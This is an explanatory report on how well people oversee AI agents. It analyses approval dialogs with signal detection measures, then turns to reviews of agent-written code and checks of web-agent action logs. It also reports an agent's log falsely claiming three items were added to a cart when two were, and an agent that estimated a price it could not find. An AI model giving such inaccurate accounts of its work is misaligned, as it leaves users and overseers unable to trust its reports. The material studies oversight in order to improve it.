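People refused more unsafe requests with the consequence dialog than with the short description, but they also refused more legitimate ones. The consequence dialog may have helped them tell the two apart, or it may only have made them refuse more often. Signal detection theory distinguishes these possibilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as this kind of detection task.

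The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Unsafe requests are more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a certain line. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the reviewer refuses, and F the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

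d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion of unsafe and safe requests, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell the two kinds of request apart. The second measure, c, is the position of the line. When c is 0, the line is midway between the two averages. A reviewer with a positive c tends to approve when in doubt, and one with a negative c tends to refuse.

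With the short description, participants refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 safe ones. H is therefore 0.45 and F is 0.083, which gives z(H) = −0.13 and z(F) = −1.38. These give d′ = 1.26 and c = 0.75. The table shows this report's calculations from the pooled counts for all four dialogs; the paper does not report these values.

| Dialog | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.450 | 0.083 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
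| Exact arguments | 0.567 | 0.100 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 0.675 | 0.125 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence dialog | 0.758 | 0.142 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People seem to have discriminated better with each addition, and they also refused more readily. Their greater readiness to refuse accounts for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. If people with the short description had kept their d′ of 1.26 and only moved their line from 0.75 to 0.19, they would have approved 33 percent of unsafe requests instead of 55 percent. Better discrimination alone, with the line still at 0.75, would have lowered unsafe approvals only to 45 percent. But moving the line alone would also have led people to refuse 21 percent of legitimate requests, and better discrimination kept that figure down to 14 percent.

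The greater readiness to refuse, measured by the fall in c, is also more certain than the rise in d′. Even if all decisions were independent, the 95 percent interval across the four dialogs would be from just below 0 to about 1.1 for the rise in d′ and from 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c. The rise of 0.17 in d′ between the log and the consequence dialog could easily be due to chance.

The calculation treats 20 people as one, which Stanislaw and Todorov recommend only when people have similar bias and sensitivity. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one approves almost all doubtful requests (c = 1) and the other refuses almost all of them (c = −1). Pooling their answers gives a d′ of only 1.28. Discrimination could therefore appear to rise partly because people with the better dialogs agreed more closely on when to refuse. Calculating d′ for each person would avoid this problem, but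 with only six unsafe requests each, many people will have refused all or none of them, and z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding 0.5 to each count in such cases, but with so few requests the score would still be very imprecise.

Stanislaw and Todorov also note that d′ is independent of bias only if suspicion varies as much among safe requests as among unsafe ones, and yes-or-no answers can't show whether it does.

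In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations that came with accounts, in varying detail, of how another model had supposedly verified them. The models caught at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 percent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 percent. Labeling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described sharply reduced these false alarms, which is some support for linking evidence to the thing it concerns, at least when the reviewer is a model.

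*What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), a study of cryptocurrency wallets, found nearly the opposite pattern in people. One group saw the raw data of each request. Another also saw a plain-language statement of what signing would do and a colored risk label. With the statement and label, approvals fell from 36.5 to 9.8 percent for a request for unlimited spending and from 32.7 to 17.7 percent for a phishing request, but rose from about 60 to 89 percent for the two low-risk requests. By the same calculation, d′ rises from about 0.6 to 2.3 across these four requests, while c stays close to 0.

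The wallet result is encouraging for dialogs that describe consequences, but the risk label gave participants something close to the answer, and many of them said they relied on it. The label may deserve much of the credit. (The paper reports 128 participants, but its percentages fit a total of 103.)

### Long chains, volunteers and a half-harmful mix

The consequence dialog was supposed to help most with cumulative violations, since people can recognize a local violation without reconstructing anything. In the experiment, it seemed to help about equally with both. People approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with the consequence dialog and 29 of 80 with the log, a difference of 9 percentage points. They approved 7 of 40 local violations with the consequence dialog and 10 of 40 with the log, a difference of 8 points. A clearer layout or greater caution could explain these results just as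 well as the combined statement does.

Participants approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps with each dialog. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files. "Built from raw invoice rows" is easy to accept when the agent copied the rows directly, but harder to check when they passed through a draft, a merged table and an export. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. With only 30 decisions per dialog, the comparison could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction, so the equal counts don't prove that the statement fails on long chains.

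The participants were volunteers reviewing invented scenarios. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they don't say whether they assigned people to the dialogs at random. If the assignment wasn't random, the groups may have differed in caution or experience before anyone saw a request.

Half of the requests were violations, so participants soon had reason to expect them. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumors in scans, people lean much more toward answering that nothing is there when targets are rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations when targets appeared in at most 30 percent of trials instead of about half. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably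 change.

Approving an agent's requests is a different task, and the shift may be smaller there. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and approval dialogs rarely give that feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean the average is too high.

Even a moderate shift toward approval would let through many more unsafe requests. Suppose that people with the consequence dialog kept their d′ of 1.77 but refused only 3 percent of legitimate requests, about the share of all requests that Claude Code users refuse. They would then approve 54 percent of unsafe requests instead of 24 percent. That is about as many as people approved with the worst dialog in the experiment. At the same refusal rate for legitimate requests, people with the short description would approve 73 percent of unsafe ones.

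Such a shift isn't necessarily a mistake. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best place to draw the line between approving and refusing depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of wrong answer does. If unsafe requests are rare, it makes sense to approve when in doubt, unless the harm is severe enough to offset their rarity. A designer who wants people to stay cautious about rare but disastrous actions therefore has to make the possible harm clear and test the dialog with realistic rates of harmful requests.

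### When the consequence statement is wrong

Every statement in the experiment was correct. In real use, the software has to find the consequences itself, and a reviewer who has learned to trust its statements may not notice when one is missing. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause automation bias. They propose showing people deliberately wrong statements to measure how many they catch.

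They tested the software separately on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It did better on local violations (38 of 40) than on cumulative ones (69 of 80). When they removed the record of which files came from which, it detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations. Without any memory of earlier steps, it detected 16.

If the software had blocked every violation and every unknown, it would have stopped 113 of the 120 unsafe requests (94 percent) and 7 of the 120 harmless ones (6 percent). People with the consequence dialog refused 76 percent of unsafe requests and 14 percent of harmless ones. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it raises the same question as Anthropic's experiment with developers about why a person should be allowed to overrule a more accurate check.

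Hossain and colleagues propose that software block clear violations itself and a person decide the unknown cases, with the dialog stating what evidence is missing. This could keep much legitimate work from being blocked. When the researchers removed part of the activity record and the software blocked every unknown case, agents completed only 76.7 percent of harmless tasks. But a person has the least evidence for deciding the unknown cases, and the experiment did not measure how well people decide them.

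## Reviewing code changes written by agents

An approval dialog covers a single action the agent has not yet taken. When a coding agent finishes a task, its user often reviews all its changes together in a diff. On GitHub, the diff is part of a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. Reviewers can comment on individual lines, ask for changes or approve the pull request.

Suppose a change to an online shop contains this line:

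`if(membershipLevel > 2 && membershipLevel < 5) { discountRate = 0.1; }`

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five files in which they had hidden a defect. According to the comment above one function, customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10 percent discount, but the code gives it only to levels 3 and 4. Only 52 of the developers found the defect.

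### From changed lines to a decision

To find the defect, a reviewer has to read the changed lines closely enough to see that "greater than 2" excludes 2. A diff helps most with this part of the review because it marks those lines.

The reviewer also has to reconstruct the code that did not change, of which a diff usually shows only a few lines. Perhaps no customer has level 2 any more, or another function already gives those customers their discount. Even the changed code can be hard to piece together. Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026), in *CG-Diff*, examined 15 pull requests and counted 110 cases in which a reader needed to read one function to understand another that used it. In 58 of these, the two functions were in different files, so a reviewer going through the diff from top to bottom would meet them separately. (One researcher made these judgments, and the team chose pull requests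 with many connected functions.)

Sometimes the missing context is outside the diff. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) analyzed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 percent named an existing part of the project that the agent had not touched. In one case, an agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a function already defined elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software missed many such references. But reviewers can only comment on context they know about, and one who doesn't know that a function exists may approve an agent's unnecessary second version.

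Next, the reviewer has to compare the code with the requirement. In the discount example, the requirement was directly above the faulty line, and half the developers still missed the contradiction. When an agent writes the code, the requirement may be in a chat that the reviewer never sees.

Finally, the reviewer has to decide what to test. A test with a level 2 customer would expose the discount defect, while tests with levels 1, 3 and 5 would all pass. An agent that misunderstands the rule can easily repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

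*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about the evidence they need before approving a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2 percent said it was sufficient to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5 percent for human-written changes. They also relied less on test coverage when the change was AI-written. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written change, and 19.4 percent said they would block a human-written one. These answers describe intentions, and people may be less strict when reviewing a real diff.

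### File order, size and layout

In the discount experiment, Fregnan and colleagues varied the order of the files. Among developers who saw the file with the discount defect first, 34 of 56 (61 percent) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36 percent) among those who saw it last. A file at the other end of the list contained a different defect, a missing `break` command that made the program apply two shipping surcharges instead of one. Developers found that defect 52 percent of the time when its file came first and 43 percent when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show whether order matters more for one defect than for the other.

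Developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, but about three quarters said afterward that a defect's position had not affected whether they found it. In *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), a survey of 1,355 developers, 63.9 percent were concerned that alphabetical file order, the usual default, might make them miss bugs. Developers may be more willing to believe that file order affects reviews in general than that it affected the one they just finished.

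The effect is harder to see in project records. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analyzed 330,343 pull requests and checked which files later needed a bug fix. The share rose from 56.7 percent for files listed first to 61.5 percent for files listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and alphabetical order also sorts files by kind, since files with similar names often do similar jobs. A later bug fix also doesn't prove that the reviewer missed anything, because the bug may have been added at another time.

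The same analysis found that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that a given file receives a comment by about 8.7 percent. With ten more files, the odds would fall by about 60 percent. Reviewers may be giving each file less attention, but the odds would also fall if they wrote the same number of comments on large and small changes.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarized in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, gives better evidence that reviewers miss errors in difficult changes. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

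There is very little evidence on how to lay out a diff of agent-written code. Fregnan and colleagues used code from before coding agents were common. Gyawali and colleagues built a display that groups functions by how they use one another rather than by file. Seven developers tried it and found their way around a change more directly than on GitHub, but the comparison didn't measure how many defects they found. They also had more trouble noticing changes outside functions, such as imports, so a reviewer could miss an outside package that an agent added without being asked.

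Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, reviewed 50 documents from companies, project maintainers and others for evidence on newer ideas, such as attaching the agent's prompts or a record of its session to the code. They found no measurements of whether any of these ideas improves review. They plan an experiment in which developers will see the diff alone or with the prompt, a short summary or the full session record. They will count the defects developers find and the false alarms they raise.

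### Labeling code as AI-written

A label is a simpler change to the display, and researchers have tested it more often. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels on some passages credited an invented AI tool and gave the supposed prompt. Each passage was labelled for only some participants, so code quality could not explain any difference between reviews of labelled and unlabelled code.

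Khojah and colleagues found that participants looked at the labeled passages for longer. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. But participants' eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign that they read the labeled passages no more thoroughly. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

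The label also led people to look for different things. Some participants trusted AI tools to get the logic right and focused on style and readability, while others expected logical errors and looked for them. A reviewer from the first group could spend a long time on the discount function, approve of its tidy layout and miss the problem with customers at level 2.

Fourteen participants used the prompt. Some looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched, and others read it first to learn what the code was for. This suggests that reviewers want the requirement next to the code. But a prompt contains only what somebody asked for, so code that matches a wrong prompt will also be wrong.

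Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings or the number of comments they wrote. They rated the same code slightly lower when it was attributed to a junior engineer instead of a very senior one. Almost all of these engineers use AI to write code, so they may see nothing unusual in such a note. The note also named a person as the author, which is different from labelling a pull request that an agent produced alone.

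Singh and colleagues varied both the label and the complexity and found no clear effect on which revisions developers accepted. But in an earlier experiment by Tang and colleagues, with only 28 students, those who knew a model had written the code put more effort into checking it and did better in some respects. A label may help a little, but designers shouldn't count on it to make reviewers catch more defects.

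### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

People caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session of permission prompts than early on, but the early and late groups were different people. *Habituation at the Gate* (June 2026) followed the same 400 people for up to six months in 2025. Each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The researchers sorted the reviews into tenths by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' pull requests at the time.

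| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews, more than half of the total, contained comments without a decision. The approval rate therefore does not measure the share of pull requests that projects eventually accepted.

Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

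The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation, mainly because of how the number of review comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those whose rate barely changed wrote about as many as before. The researchers argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but still inspect the code as closely.

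However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. If approving reviews never contained comments, the other 72.1 percent of reviews in the first tenth would have averaged 1.4 comments each. At that same average, the last tenth, where only 57.6 percent of reviews did not approve, would have had 0.81 comments per review, close to the observed 0.79. This is an extreme case, since some approvals do come with comments, but almost the whole decline could have happened without anyone reading less carefully.

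It is also plausible that the reviewers' growing trust was justified, because the agents received updates during 2025. The researchers point out that approval rose more with each reviewer's experience than with the date, but the two are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes. People who reviewed several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which could be because the reviewers changed or because all three agents improved.

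In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The pattern could still come from habituation to agents, better code from agents, or reviewers learning which tasks to give an agent. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), people who respond to agents' pull requests are often steering the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

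Workload may have contributed too. The typical time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that was presumably waiting time, and someone with a long queue might read each change faster. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers in general therefore don't seem to be approving agents' code without checking it, although the extra rounds could also mean that the code needed more repairs.

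The study didn't measure defects, so its data can't show that any of the additional approvals were wrong. If the share of good changes rose from 28 to 42 percent, the approval rate of a reviewer who approved every good change and no bad ones would rise just as it did among the 400 people on GitHub.

The data also leave out changes that nobody reviewed. Treude and Baltes cite a comparison of organizations' periods of lowest and highest AI use by Faros AI, a company that analyzes developers' work. In the periods of highest use, 31.3 percent more pull requests were merged without any review. Some of these may have been reviewed elsewhere, since developers who discuss a change with the agent leave no comments on the pull request.

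### Thirty-six programmers and defects they could not see

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted defects in a coding agent's code. Thirty-six programmers, most with intermediate Python skills, each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.

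Participants could read the requirements, edit the code, run it with their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but they were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). One participant did not work on the last task. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79 percent), participants rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident about the code they had left broken as about the code they had fixed.

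| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that follow directly after each other | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Report the status of machines | Uses the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
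| Order a waiting list | Uses the first request in the file instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The overall figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects were chosen, since the rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across them. The hardest defect resembles the discount defect, because a single wrong comparison sign affects only the boundary case.

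Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More careful people may take longer, but the 10.8 minutes also includes time spent repairing the defect. The times in the table don't support a minimum review time either, because people fixed the most defects in the billing task, which took the least time, and the fewest in the class-merging task, which took longer than most.

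When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent about 62 percent of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. This is another reason to be careful about judging GitHub reviewers' effort by how much they write. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the length of their eye jumps did not clearly differ between the two tasks, which weakens the case for using eye-jump length to measure thorough reading, as Khojah and colleagues did.

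The participants' job was in some ways easier than reviewing an agent's pull request. They worked in an editor rather than a diff view, had the requirements, and could run the code, which many people reviewing a pull request don't do. Each task concerned a single function, so they had almost no surrounding code to understand. But many were less experienced than professional reviewers, and some said the tasks felt unimportant, so 39 percent is not an estimate of how many defects reviewers catch at work.

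### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether an obvious failure makes people more careful with the next task. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The failure may have made people alert, and a single success may have made them relax again.

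The numbers don't fit this explanation well. Participants who had not yet seen a failing task in that round fixed 14 of 36 silent defects, or 39 percent. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, people with a correct task in between should have fallen back to about 39 percent, not to 9 percent. That group had only six people, so a few weak programmers could account for the result. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the overall rates imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 2 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, and it would be unwise to base a design on it.

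### Where checking broke down

The billing task shows how a person can check an agent's code and still miss the defect. The program was supposed to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds as well.

Suppose a participant runs the example that came with the task and gets a correct result, because the example doesn't expose the problem. The participant then sensibly tests the requirements with a cancelled charge, but the code handles cancellations correctly. Only a test with a refund reveals the defect. If a member pays $40 and gets $40 back, the total should be zero, but the program calculates $40. The participant still has to notice that this is wrong, correct the code and test it again.

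Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of participants' actions to determine how far they got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. The right-hand column illustrates each outcome with the billing task.

| How the task ended | Number of tasks | What this would mean for billing |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: relied on the required checks | 6 | Moves on as soon as the checks pass |
| Missed: made only general checks | 23 | Reruns the example or asks the agent to check its code |
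| Missed: tested a different risk | 5 | Tries a cancelled charge |
| Missed: did not recognize the evidence | 5 | Sees $40 and thinks it is right |
| Missed: recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Changes how the code treats refunds but gets it wrong |
| Fixed after a targeted test | 26 | Tests a refund, corrects the code and tests again |
| Fixed in another way | 2 | Spots the mistake while reading the code |

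Only 6 of the 43 misses involved people who did no checking of their own. In another 23, they checked something, but nothing that related to a particular requirement. Once participants had evidence that exposed the defect, they recognized it in 30 of 35 cases. Most of them therefore needed help with choosing a test, not with understanding its result. (Sorting participants' actions into these stages took some judgment. A second researcher coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75 percent of the time.)

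Automation bias explains only some of these missed errors. It fits people who accepted the passing checks or asked the agent whether its own code was correct. But someone who tests a cancelled charge is looking for independent evidence and picks a test that doesn't expose the error.

Seeing the checks pass probably encouraged participants to stop looking for defects. One participant said of the checks and test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The agent's first version passed the checks in four of the six tasks, but it contained a defect in two of those four. Passing code probably has defects less often in ordinary work, but a pass never shows that the code meets requirements the checks don't test.

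A display could make this limit visible by replacing "All checks passed" in the billing task with "Charges: tested. Cancellations: tested. Refunds: not tested." Dissanayake and colleagues recommend highlighting untested requirements but have not tried it. Like a consequence statement in an approval dialog, such a list could mislead a reviewer if the software left out an item, such as the refund requirement.

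Feedback may also help people choose better tests. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed a fuller set of checks. In the next three, they fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They did their own checking about as often as before but recognized the defect more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice or from suspecting a trap, which one participant admitted doing. Their confidence hardly changed. People reviewing agents' code at work rarely learn so soon what they have missed, but a team could seed known defects and tell reviewers afterward which ones they let through.

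## Reading the action logs of a web-browsing agent

When an agent compares prices or fills a shopping cart, its user gets an answer and a log of how the agent reached it, but no diff to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can check such an agent's work, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research program that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files.

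Magentic-UI first shows a plan, which the user can edit. As the agent works, the program logs each action as a line of text, grouped under the steps of the plan. A user who collapses a group sees a short summary of it. A live view of the browser appears next to the text, and the program also saves this view as a series of screenshots. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, it gives a final answer with a summary of what it did.

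The screenshots show what the browser displayed. The agent writes the plan, the descriptions, the summaries and the final answer, and it can get any of them wrong.

### Three items in the log and two in the cart

All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. In the first study, they ran three tasks at once, as people might when they leave an agent to work in the background.

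| Task | Wrong results | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing from the cart |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll to the site's appetizer section |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated the youth price |

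These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or failed for technical reasons. They measure how well the person and the agent did together, so a wrong result doesn't always mean someone misread the log. In the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price six times and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

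This participant read the log correctly, but the log was wrong. A shorter or better organized log may help when people misread an accurate log, such as the chronological one in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. When the log itself is wrong, a clearer layout only makes the false statement easier to read, so the user needs evidence that the agent did not write, such as a picture of the cart.

Believing the false log still counts as a use error. The agent's false statement was a malfunction, but it wasn't the only cause, because the browser showed the real cart and nothing in the interface prompted the participant to compare it with the log. A designer could display the cart next to the agent's statement about it.

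Participants often found even accurate logs hard to use, because the logs were long and repetitive. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 runs by web-browsing agents and marked the steps that someone would have to see to check the answer. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed. Most of the others were scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

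Even a short log doesn't help people who decide not to check. One participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the result anyway.

### Why a sensible process hid errors

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarizing a log. They made the summaries by hand, which let them test the designs before building software to produce them. Participants imagined they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could open screenshots from each summary, and the full log was always available.

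The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had completed. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

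| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". But an agent can choose a reasonable process and carry it out badly.

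One flowchart task was to find hikes in Yellowstone with high ratings and recommendations from at least three people with children. A sensible agent would look up the hikes, open their reviews, check the ratings and look for mentions of children. A flowchart of those actions would look the same whether the agent had read the reviews properly or missed half of them. The agent's answer included one trail that didn't qualify and left out three that did.

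A flowchart can reveal that a step is missing. One participant found an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart is much less useful when the agent took every step but did one of them badly. The specification display partly avoids this problem by directing attention to the conditions the answer must meet.

The specification display's higher score is weak evidence that it works better, because each display came with different tasks and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. With so few judgments, the difference between 9 and 15 could also be chance. Participants spent longest on the specification display and went back to the full log eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. This extra checking could explain some of its higher score. Some participants also found the checklist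 confusing because it didn't follow the order of events.

Another weakness of the ticks was that the researchers ticked any requirement the log described as completed, even when the agent had not completed it. In the pizza order, a checklist made this way would have had a tick next to all three items.

### Faster checking, but more confidence in missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification display with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot, and highlighted the evidence. Participants could also open the original website.

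Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
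| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | – |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The slight rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary log. When participants did catch an error, they were about 41 seconds faster with the new interface.

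The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.6 compared with 5.0). With the new interface, both groups were about equally confident, which removed a useful sign that an answer needed another look. A person who feels unsure might check again before buying the annual passes, though the study didn't test what people would do next.

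Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have caused some of the extra confidence. One participant said the check marks made the system seem "100% confident", but they were again based on the agent's own account, including its mistakes.

Ticks and highlights also draw attention to what the agent found, but some errors are omissions. One task was to find which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined the board. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three. A participant could confirm everything in the log about that person and still accept an incomplete answer. Many participants checked parts with a clear right or wrong result, such as the arithmetic, and overlooked errors elsewhere.

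HANSEL, a system by Zhang and colleagues, picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and opens them as live pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. If the agent searched for apartments in the wrong city, the user can see this and change the city on the page. The live page is better evidence than a tick because its contents come from the website.

In a study of HANSEL, 14 people each checked eight answers, half with HANSEL and half with a display of the answer, its sources and the full log. On tasks they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They got 46 of 56 tasks right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model that chooses the pages for HANSEL missed about 14 percent of those that people had marked as necessary.

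### What 12 participants can support

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate it. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ observations with averages M₁ and M₂ and a pooled standard deviation s, it is approximately

g = (1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)) × (M₂ − M₁)/s

People caught 13 errors with each interface. The times differed by 41.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that the new interface was faster. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For accuracy, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a version of this measure suited to people who tried both interfaces.

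These labels don't show how certain an effect is. The interval for time runs from a large improvement to a slight slowdown, so even the faster error finding could be due to chance. The errors caught with the new interface may also have been easier than those caught with the log, and so quicker to find.

The result for accuracy is equally uncertain. People caught the same number of errors with each interface, but with only 24 wrong answers per interface, that is compatible with a true difference of about 28 percentage points in either direction. This is too little data to conclude that the new interface has no effect on how many errors people catch.

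Of the nine reported effects, only the one on confidence in missed errors has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine results were independent, the chance of at least one interval that excludes zero would still be about 37 percent.

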